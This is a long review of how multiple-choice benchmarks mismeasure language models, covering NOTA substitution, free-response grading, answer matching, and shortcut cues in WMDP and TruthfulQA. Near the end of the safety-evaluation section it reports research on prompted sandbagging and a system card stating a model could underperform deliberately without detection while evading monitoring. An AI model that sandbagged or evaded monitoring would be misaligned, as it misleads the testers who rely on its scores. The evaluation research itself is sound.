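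To measure how much a model gained from the options, the researchers defined an exploitation score:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the model's accuracy when it has the options before reasoning, A_FT is its free-response accuracy, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% in free response, E is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. The formula compares the model with a hypothetical one that answers the same 60% of items correctly and guesses at random on the rest. The hypothetical model would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%, so the real model scored 20 percentage points higher than guessing would explain.

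Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. According to the paper, the difference was even larger for reasoning models, but this can't be true of o3. It scored 77.3% in free response, so it could gain at most 22.7 points, and with four options its E could not exceed 0.17. Size did not predict E among the reasoning models, and the three with the highest scores all had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

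"Exploitation" is a harsh name for some of what E measures. A model can use the options to check its arithmetic, to learn what form the answer should take, or to recognise a fact it could not recall. These are all advantages of the format, but only some of them let the model answer without the knowledge that the item should test.

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-response ability if models finish reasoning before they see the options. The evidence comes mostly from models without reasoning training, because reasoning models keep reasoning once they see the options. Qwen3 models were an exception because the researchers could switch off their reasoning for the final choice. After the researchers corrected for what each model could get from the options alone, all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they could reason about the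 options along with the question.

Piercy and colleagues found a different pattern in AI agents that search videos for an answer. The agents searched without the options and saw them only when making the final choice. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was within 3.4 points of what the agents scored when they had the options from the start. Seeing the options early therefore helped the search little. This doesn't contradict the result for text, because the agents could still reason about the options at the last step, with all their evidence in view.

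### NOTA without a stem

Raman and colleagues also included a NOTA option in the lists without stems, where it replaced the correct option in a quarter of the four-option items and a distractor in the rest. Reasoning models chose NOTA 56% of the time and the other models 30%, although it was correct in only 25% of items. In their reasoning text, the reasoning models often treated the item as a possible trick question and NOTA as the usual answer to such questions.

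When the question was restored, DeepSeek-R1-70B chose NOTA on 58% of the items where NOTA was correct and on 6% of the others. So the same kind of model can choose NOTA too often or too rarely, depending on what else is in the prompt.

NOTA also cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models in the choices-only test from 12.6 points to 5.3. The reasoning models might have been relying on cues in the correct option, but the accuracy of any model that picks NOTA more than half the time will move towards chance, whatever cues remain.

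### How strictly to mark a free response

Marking free responses too strictly makes the options look more helpful than they are. If the model in the worked example answered 70% of the questions correctly but the marker accepted only 60% of its answers, its true E would be 0.125 instead of 0.20.

Raman and colleagues marked answers with a program. For numbers, it rounds the reference answer to the precision of the model's answer and requires an exact match. If the reference is 35.2 and a model writes 35.19, it gets no mark, though it would surely have picked 35.2 from a list. The printed code also rejects 35, because it converts the number to 35.0 and then requires the first decimal place to match. The paper describes a rule based on significant figures, which would accept 35.

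The paper gives a rough limit on the size of this problem. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, the correct option was closest to its free response about 23% of the time. Nearly all rounding errors should be among these cases, so rounding can explain only a minority of the reasoning models' gains. For Gemma 3 12B the figure was 86%, so much of its apparent gain could come from the marking. This check would miss correct answers in an unexpected form.

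Piercy and colleagues directly measured the effect of marking. Two language models rated each free response from 0 to 100 against the reference answer, and the researchers varied the rating a response needed to earn a mark.

| Rating needed for a mark | Average lead of multiple choice over free response |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 points |
| 60 | 15.2 points |
| 70 | 20.7 points |
| 80 | 29.1 points |
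| 90 | 42.2 points |

The answers are the same in every row, so changing the marking threshold alone can triple the gap. The two judges also differed by up to 11.9 points on the same set of answers when the threshold was 80.

On EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options and 22.6% in free response with the stricter judge. When a language model instead matched each free response to the nearest option, the score rose to 73.9%. The 22.6% is probably too low, because the options in EgoSchema are long sentences that few answers would reproduce in full. The 73.9% is probably too high, since a vague answer counts as correct if it is closer to the correct option than to the others. The estimated loss without options is therefore 58 points or about 7, depending on the scoring method. The same uncertainty affects the medical studies, whose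 estimates of this loss ranged from a few points to more than 50.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues, who also trained the choices-only classifier, propose a more reliable way to grade free responses. The model under test sees only the stem and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, as it would if it had to grade the answer without a reference.

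The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in July 2025, using hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program can check the answers to these problems, so they used its results as the standard for comparison. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Method | Agreement with the checked free responses |
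|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Accepting or rejecting each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of the options after the stem alone | 0.07 |

In about 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct option but gave a wrong free response. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, though, because the matcher marks the same answer that the program checked, while a multiple-choice result comes from a new attempt at the problem. Even a second free response would not always agree with the first. Measuring agreement between two free-response attempts would show how much of the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 comes from the options.

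For questions answered in words, the researchers had people mark 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Small matchers such as Qwen3-4B agreed with the human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested scored 60%. Some models also changed rank.

In a test of 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher. The models wrote shorter replies without options, which saved enough to cover the cost of the matcher. When they had options, they tended to solve the problem first and, if their answer was not on the list, to try again or go through the options one by one.

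The method has limits. A question such as "give an example of a graph that contains a cycle" has infinitely many correct answers, and few will match the reference. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by writing a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

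The main drawback of free response is that more than half of the items were unusable because they were not specific enough to answer without options or lacked a single correct answer. The remaining items came disproportionately from science and mathematics, where NOTA substitution is also most reliable. Free response is therefore least available as a control in fields such as law and ethics, where a drop in accuracy is hardest to interpret.

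## Altered options in safety evaluations

Developers and outside testers also use question sets to judge whether a model is safe to release. If a test of dangerous knowledge scores a model too high, the developer may restrict a harmless model, and if it scores the model too low, the developer may release a dangerous one without enough protection. Testers therefore need to know whether a flaw in the test raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

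### What WMDP measures

Many researchers measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The final version has 3,668 four-option items on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

A public test can't include questions on how to make a weapon, because the answer key would spread the information. WMDP instead covers topics that come before the hazardous knowledge, lie close to it or form part of it. A cyberweapon, for instance, needs a payload and a trigger, so some items cover such components. Experts wrote the items, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

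A WMDP score is therefore indirect evidence of whether a model could help with misuse. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to do so. But a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. The inference from a low score assumes that picking the right option is easier than producing the same information unaided.

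Researchers also use WMDP to test unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove knowledge from a model. In an early version of their paper, Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology items from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still evaluates its unlearning method by ordinary accuracy on WMDP items. The UK AI Security Institute's public library of tests also includes WMDP, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page.

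### Biology items that models can answer without the stem

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing text about risky biology from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. To measure the result, they needed to know how many of WMDP's 1,273 biology items a model could answer without that knowledge.

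Always choosing the longest option gave an accuracy of 46%. The researchers then ran a choices-only test on three larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three were correct on the same 405 items (31.8%). If their successes had been independent, the share would have been about 14%, so the models probably relied on similar cues or knowledge. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the items, because its reported knowledge ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

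Dropping the 405 items left a robust subset of 868. The published scores imply that the three models averaged about 30% on this subset without the stem, which is not far above chance. A stronger model could still do much better, as GPT-5.6 did on the Ukrainian judges' exam after Ovcharov filtered that exam with a weaker model.

The table compares a model trained on unfiltered data with two trained on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some of them.

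| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

(The strongly filtered model's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, eight items fewer than the published 39.9%.)

The filtered models look more knowledgeable on the full set than on the robust subset. The strongly filtered model scores 15 points above chance on the full set and 10 points above chance on the robust subset. A program that always picked the longest option would beat both filtered models on the full set, so a score of 40% there is poor evidence that a model has learned any dangerous biology.

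The shortcut items can also hide part of a safeguard's effect. The weak filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on the full set but 51% on the robust subset, though sampling error could explain much of that difference. For the strong filter, the two figures were almost the same, at 46% and 47%.

In percentage points, however, the filters had the largest effect on the shortcut items. The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on those items and by only 8.5 on the robust items. If the shortcut items required only test-taking tricks, removing biology from the training data should hardly have affected the scores. One of the items that O'Brien and colleagues print is about an enzyme's role in influenza virus replication. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only accurate description of the enzyme, so a model that has learned some virology could pick it without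 the stem. The robust subset therefore probably leaves out some items that test the relevant knowledge. It is more useful for measuring the knowledge a filtered model retains than for measuring how much the filter removed.

Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 such questions. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

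### A version without listed options

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them a list of options. They ran each item four times, following the stem with a different option each time, and computed the probability the model assigned to that option's text. After adjusting for length, they counted the most probable option as the model's answer. For the Canberra item, the model received the question followed by "Sydney" in one run and by "Canberra" in another, so it could not compare the options to pick the odd one out.

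This method doesn't work for options such as "all of the above" or for stems that ask which option is the most harmful. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove 197 such items, leaving 1,076. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on these, and the filtered models scored at about chance. Other models' scores also dropped a lot. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on all ordinary items, 64.6% on the robust subset and 46.3% without listed options.

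The chance-level scores suggest that filtering removed almost all of the knowledge, but this way of scoring can miss some of what a model knows. A model may assign the correct option a low probability because it would have worded the answer differently. When Chandak and colleagues scored mathematics problems in a similar way, the results agreed with the model's free responses hardly better than chance. The unfiltered model also scored only 11 points above chance, which left little room to measure a loss.

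Unlearning can affect recall and recognition differently. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that one training method strongly prevented a model from recalling hazardous answers but left it able to recognise them among options, which free-response tests alone would not have shown. They consider recognition much less harmful, but took the result as a warning that the method might fail in other ways too.

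A score can also be suspiciously low. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on biology, well below the 46% that always choosing the longest option would score, and below O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained without most of the relevant text. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology should still have gained some points from cues in the options, such as length. Unlearning may have damaged how the model handles any text that sounds hazardous. But Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the unlearned model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance, which supports their view that the knowledge was gone.

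### TruthfulQA

A high score is a reason for concern on WMDP but reassuring on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The same kind of shortcut therefore makes a model look safer than it is on TruthfulQA.

The original multiple-choice version has one correct option and four or five distractors, many of which paraphrase each other. One question is what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. A third option is drug use, so the fourth, the loss of innocence in children, stands out.

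In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner describes how he and Mark Kurzeja turned these two tricks into a simple decision tree that never uses the question. The tree rules out options that imply another option, separately looks for the odd one out, and guesses from whichever step leaves fewer options. They calculated from hand-labelled questions that it could reach 79.6% accuracy, compared with about 22% for random guessing, but it scored 66.6% when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the tricks.

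The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, which Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) describe in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*. They chose each distractor to resemble the correct option in format and length where possible. They also defended earlier results, noting that the original scoring method computed the probability of each option separately and that models could use the shortcut only once people began listing all the options in the prompt. Nearly all models also scored higher on the two-option version, which Evans and colleagues took as a sign that the extra distractors had not helped the models.

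The second argument is weak because guessing succeeds half the time with two options. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest. It scores 80% with two options and about 69% on the longer lists. Even if the tricks doubled its success at guessing on the longer lists, it would score only about 78%. A model could therefore rely heavily on the tricks and still do better on the two-option version.

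The two-option version also contains cues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier picked the correct option 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of that accuracy could come from recognising true statements. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) isolated the contribution of style by reducing each answer to six features, including its length, its number of negations and how much it hedges. A simple statistical model trained on these features separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy.

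Negation was the most useful cue. *Judging by the Cover* reports on its project summary page that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The gap is partly natural, because "no" is often the right reply to a question built on a misconception. But it also means a model could score higher by generally favoring negative answers.

Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that did most to reinforce these cues, which left 476 of the original 790. On the cleaned set, the six features gave only 52.2% accuracy. The ranking of 14 open models changed little (correlation 0.915), so the cues had probably not distorted comparisons between models much. They had a larger effect on classifiers trained on the benchmark. To measure this, the researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features typical of a true one, and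 checked them by hand. On these pairs, where guessing would give 50%, a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27% after training on the full benchmark and 45% after training on the cleaned set.

Answer length is an even more obvious cue in the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented answers. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A model that simply labeled long answers as invented would appear to be good at detecting fabrication.

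### Which way each error runs

Whether an error causes a false alarm or false reassurance depends on both the flaw and the purpose of the test:

| Flaw | Effect on the score | Test of dangerous knowledge | Test of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in the options | Too high | False alarm | False reassurance |
| Reluctance to choose a correct NOTA option | Too low | False reassurance | False alarm |
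| Refusals marked as wrong answers | Too low | False reassurance | False alarm |

The second row matters for any developer who alters a hazard test. Suppose a model can state the correct answer to 80% of the items in such a test. With four ordinary options, lucky guesses raise its score to 85%. The developer then replaces every correct option with NOTA. The model chooses NOTA on half the items it knows and on none of the others, so its score falls to 40%. The developer could report that accuracy fell by more than half and that the model only matches patterns. But a person who wanted the information would ask an open question and still get the right answer 80% of the time.

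The drop would not be reassuring even if memorisation did cause it, because a fact the model remembered is as useful to someone planning an attack as one it worked out. The distinction does matter in a debate about reasoning.

Li and colleagues' rule about low scores also does not apply to an altered test. The rule holds only if the test is easier than the misuse it stands for, but a NOTA option can make an item harder for reasons unrelated to dangerous knowledge, as Llama 3 8B's large gain from brief NOTA training suggests.

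A high score despite the NOTA substitution is useful evidence that a model has the ability being tested, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. A model that accepts a wrong option might also mislead an attacker, but the attacker can rephrase the question or ask the model to show its reasoning. A defender of the developer could argue that an attack takes more than isolated facts, but the developer would still need to show the weakness in tasks that resemble an attack.

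Some decisions are now close enough for such errors to matter. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

### How testers handle options now

Recent tests of dangerous knowledge often do not use questions with a single correct option. In April 2026, before GPT-5.5 was released, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it on questions that had several correct options and questions that listed no correct option.

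Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and the model must select every correct option. For example, a question in this format might ask which of Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth are state capitals. The model would have to choose every city except Canberra, so finding the single most likely option would not be enough. With five options, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% when exactly one option is correct.

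This format is more likely to understate knowledge. A model that judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 59% of the time. GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% is therefore less informative than its comparison with human experts. It scored higher than every expert who took the test, although the experts often answered only some of the questions.

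Another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and points it must leave out. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. There are no answer options to help the model, but the score depends on how strict the list is.

SecureBio reports refusals separately because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on World Class Bio when SecureBio left out the roughly 16% of questions the model refused. Counting those as wrong would lower its score to about 48%, below GPT-5.5's. A score that excludes refusals becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of a test, because the few questions it answers may not be typical of the rest. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of the questions on particularly dangerous pathogens.

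SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks that required software tools, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours talking with the model. In some of the tasks, the model stated that it could not help but then supplied part of the solution. A tester who recorded only the refusal would have underestimated the risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers a later model, again combines four sets of knowledge questions with other kinds of tests.

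All these scores assume that the model is trying to do well. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* found that a small model clustered its answers on certain letters when told to underperform. Stronger models may leave fewer such signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

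## Competing explanations for an accuracy drop

Deliberate underperformance is only one reason a model may score below its ability. When accuracy falls after researchers alter the options, there are at least six other, more ordinary explanations. The change may have removed an answer the model had memorised, or a cue that gave the answer away. The model may avoid "none of the above" options, or it may follow an instruction to choose from a list with no right answer. The item itself may have become ambiguous, or simply harder.

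The possible explanations depend on the alteration. Obedience, for example, matters mainly when researchers delete the correct option and demand a letter. Replacing the correct option with NOTA is the hardest change to interpret, because every explanation except obedience could then apply.

### Controls for each explanation

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall of a published item | Make the same change to new items on the same subject and at the same level | The drop is much larger on the published items |
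| Lost shortcut | Show the model the original options without the stem | The drop is concentrated in items that the model can answer without the stem |
| Reluctance to choose NOTA | Ask for a free response, and try NOTA on very easy items | The model writes the right answer but picks a distractor when NOTA is correct |
| Ambiguous item | Have experts answer the altered items | Experts also choose an option that the key marks as wrong |
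| Obedience to an instruction to choose | Remove the instruction, or warn that the list may be wrong | The model starts to object |
| Harder task | Give the altered items to people who know the subject | They lose accuracy too |

Several explanations can be true of the same model, so researchers need to run more than one control on the same items. Even when a control shows that a model used a shortcut, the model may not have relied on shallow cues. Balepur and colleagues found that models without the question stem often ruled out false options, a skill the full item also tests.

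New items of matching difficulty are hard to find, as the comparison between MMLU and the Spanish entrance exam showed. Researchers can instead test a model's memory directly. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) did this for a life-science benchmark that supplies a dossier of evidence and asks for a prediction about clinical development. The researchers withheld the dossier, asked for the recorded outcome and allowed the answer "unknown". Of the definite answers, 83.6% were correct and 93.7% matched the earlier predictions.

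General knowledge of biology could explain that match. The researchers therefore asked how many development programmes the source database listed, which is hard to work out from biology. The answers tended to rise with the real numbers (correlation 0.65), which suggests memorization of the records. The equivalent test for an exam is to hide a distractor and ask for its wording, as Ovcharov did with the Ukrainian judges' exam. This test can show that a model has memorized an item, but not that it used that memory to answer.

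### One drop that fits two opposite stories

Suppose two models both score about 90% on ordinary four-option items and 62% when NOTA replaces the correct option. Model A can solve 87% of the items without help from the options, but it chooses NOTA on only 70% of those. Model B can solve only 60% without that help, and on another 27% it recognises the correct option if it is listed. Both guess on the remaining 13%.

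| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solves without options | 87% | 60% |
| Recognises the correct option only when listed | 0% | 27% |
| Lucky guesses on the other 13% | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| **Accuracy on ordinary items** | **90.25%** | **90.25%** |
| Picks NOTA on items it solves | 70% of 87% = 60.9% | 100% of 60% = 60% |
| Picks NOTA on items it can't solve | 10% of 13% = 1.3% | 5% of 40% = 2% |
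| **Accuracy with NOTA as answer** | **62.2%** | **62.0%** |
| **Free response** | **87%** | **60%** |

Model A can complete nearly every step but goes wrong at the last one. Model B needs the right answer to be listed for 30% of the ordinary items it gets right. Readers could not tell which model was tested if researchers reported only the fall in accuracy from 90% to 62%.

Using NOTA as a distractor would not separate the two models. If each model answers questions in the same way as before, both score about 91% in that condition, because Model B can still recognise the correct option. Free response does separate them, with scores of 87% and 60%.

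But free response can't separate Model A from a model with no bad habit. Suppose a third model also solves 87% of the items and readily chooses NOTA, but 30% of the altered items have a second-best answer that it reasonably picks. Like Model A, it would score about 62% with NOTA and 87% in free response. A rate of 30% is realistic, since the clinician in the medical study rejected 32 of 100 altered items. Only an expert check would show that the items were at fault.

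Free-response testing also doesn't show why Model B needs the options. It may have memorised the published answer, used a cue in the wording, or learned the fact only well enough to pick it out from the options, as a student might recognise "Canberra". The first two would be much stronger reasons to doubt its original score than the third.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance, because people and animals can know more than they show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies this distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, a native English speaker who once says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

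Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But they stare longer, apparently surprised, when researchers show them objects that float without support. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their throats. Researchers avoided that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee sign language, but it never mastered the grammar, which made the case for a missing ability much stronger.

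Free response works the same way for NOTA items, removing the option that a model may tend to avoid while keeping the problem. Model A would then succeed, as the infants did, while Model B would still fail on many items.

Firestone also describes an experiment that resembles the questions with no correct option. Image-recognition programs, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a short list of labels, people agreed with the program more often than chance. They presumably chose "crossword puzzle" because no other label fitted better, not because they believed they were looking at one. Similarly, a model that answers "B" to a sum with no correct option may only be selecting the option that fits best.

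This argument could excuse any failure. Firestone avoids this by asking researchers to name the obstacle and then remove it or allow for it. Some failures remain even then. For example, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither low visual acuity nor a restricted list of labels could explain the result. Anyone who attributes a NOTA accuracy drop to reluctance should likewise show that the model does better when the NOTA option is removed.

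### Task demands

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such obstacles affect weak models more than strong ones. They call these obstacles task demands, meaning challenges unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning sums into word problems changes the task demands of an arithmetic test even if the arithmetic stays the same, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

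Researchers compared the answers that 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, produced freely with the answers they chose from given options. A model's choice was the option to which it gave the higher probability. Some problems were number patterns to complete. Others had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much is the coat? It costs $1.50, though many people would say $3.

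On the number patterns, the advantage of forced choice over free production shrank as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant. The trend was not significant on the tempting problems, where the larger models strongly favored the tempting answer no matter how the researchers asked the question.

This complicates the use of free response as a control. Hu and Frank count writing an answer as the more demanding task, so a small model that scores 60% in free response may be able to solve more than 60% of the items. A high free-response score is therefore strong evidence that a model can solve the items, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't.

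Raman and colleagues measured much the same gap but attribute the extra accuracy with options to models exploiting the format, whereas Hu and Frank attribute it to ability that models fail to show when they must write their own answers. The two conclusions partly concern different models. Hu and Frank tested base models, which had no further training in answering questions and may fail to write the answer they rank highest. Raman and colleagues found the largest gaps in large models that write answers fluently, so difficulty with writing is a less likely explanation for those models. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right for any particular model.

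### What the altered test measures

Rejecting every listed option might be part of the reasoning being tested or a separate demand of the task. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the first view and present "exhaustive answer verification" as the strength of their method. A lawyer might agree that rejecting three partly defensible statements is legal reasoning, but it is a different skill from picking the best of four, so there is less reason to expect an unchanged score.

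This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability researchers want to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition. Only 16% of all the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

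They recommend separately testing any skill that the format requires other than the ability of interest. For NOTA, researchers could use items that every model can solve, such as 2 + 2 with the options 3, 5, 6 and "none of the other answers". If Model A also accepts NOTA on 70% of these, dividing its 62% by 0.70 gives 89%, close to the 87% that it can really solve. Model B would accept NOTA every time, so its estimate would stay at 62%. The correction assumes that a model is equally reluctant to choose NOTA on easy and hard items. That may well be false, but even a rough estimate would be enough to distinguish these two models.

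Bean and colleagues also advise researchers to study the errors themselves. The test measures what it should if a model's mistakes on altered items are mistakes in medicine or law. But when a model reaches the right answer, notes that it is missing and picks the nearest option, as GPT-5-mini did in mathematics, the score also reflects how the model handles a missing answer.

Another check compares scores across tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a NOTA score measures reasoning, it should therefore correlate with free-response scores on hard problems and should not depend mainly on how often a model accepts NOTA when asked for 2 + 2.

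Some items leave little room for reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is the name of a logical fallacy, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. Nobody could work out that name from the question without having seen it before. If NOTA replaces it, a model still has to remember the name to be sure it is missing. The altered item tests memory as much as the original did, so a drop in accuracy on it provides very little evidence about reasoning.

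### Why a small drop does not prove reasoning

A program that cannot reason could score 100% on the NOTA test by storing the stem and correct answer of every item in the benchmark. It would pick the stored answer if that answer was listed, and NOTA if not. It would score 100% before and after the substitution, with NOTA as a distractor, and in free response, so testing it on new items would be the only way to show that it cannot reason.

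A model can also do well by choosing NOTA whenever it can't find the answer. This habit can come from training, as it partly did with Llama 3 8B, or from treating the question as a trick. A small drop in accuracy is therefore convincing evidence of reasoning only if the model also rarely chooses NOTA wrongly and gets similar results on unpublished items.

### Does the cause matter to a user?

An accuracy drop matters in medicine whatever its explanation, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off if the model could have identified the right one. Bedi and colleagues argue that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% "would be unreliable in clinical settings, where novel presentations are common". Their claim is about performance and doesn't depend on whether the model reasons.

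It does need the altered items to resemble clinical use. A new patient has new symptoms, whereas the NOTA items kept the same patient and changed the answer options. Most people also don't give chatbots a list of options. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of user-shared conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Still, a doctor does give a chatbot such a list when asking it to choose between two diagnoses.

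What to do next also depends on the cause. If a model is biased against rejecting the options, a changed prompt or brief training may be enough. If it lacks the medical knowledge, neither will help much. If the items were ambiguous, there may be nothing wrong with the model. Bedi and colleagues' advice to keep a doctor in charge is sensible in all three cases, but when they call for models that "prioritize reasoning over pattern recognition", they assume that reliance on pattern recognition caused the drop.

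### Proofs without answer options

The broadest claim, that falling scores show that language models do not reason, also has to be consistent with what models do without answer options. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

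Recall can't explain that proof, because no earlier proof existed. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The models also solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the solution was the opposite of what most researchers expected. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) announced the result in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title refers ironically to a 2021 phrase that dismisses language models as repeaters of text.

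If reasoning means getting from premises to a conclusion by manipulating symbols, these models reason. That doesn't show that the models of 2023 to 2025 reasoned this way when they answered MMLU, or that a model that can prove a theorem also reasons about business ethics. Mathematics was already the subject where the NOTA substitution reduced accuracy least.

Newer models can still do badly on NOTA items, as GPT-6 Luna did on the rheumatology cases in the same month as OpenAI's proofs. Giving Luna the same cases without answer options would show whether it couldn't reach the correct diagnosis or only failed to reject the wrong options.
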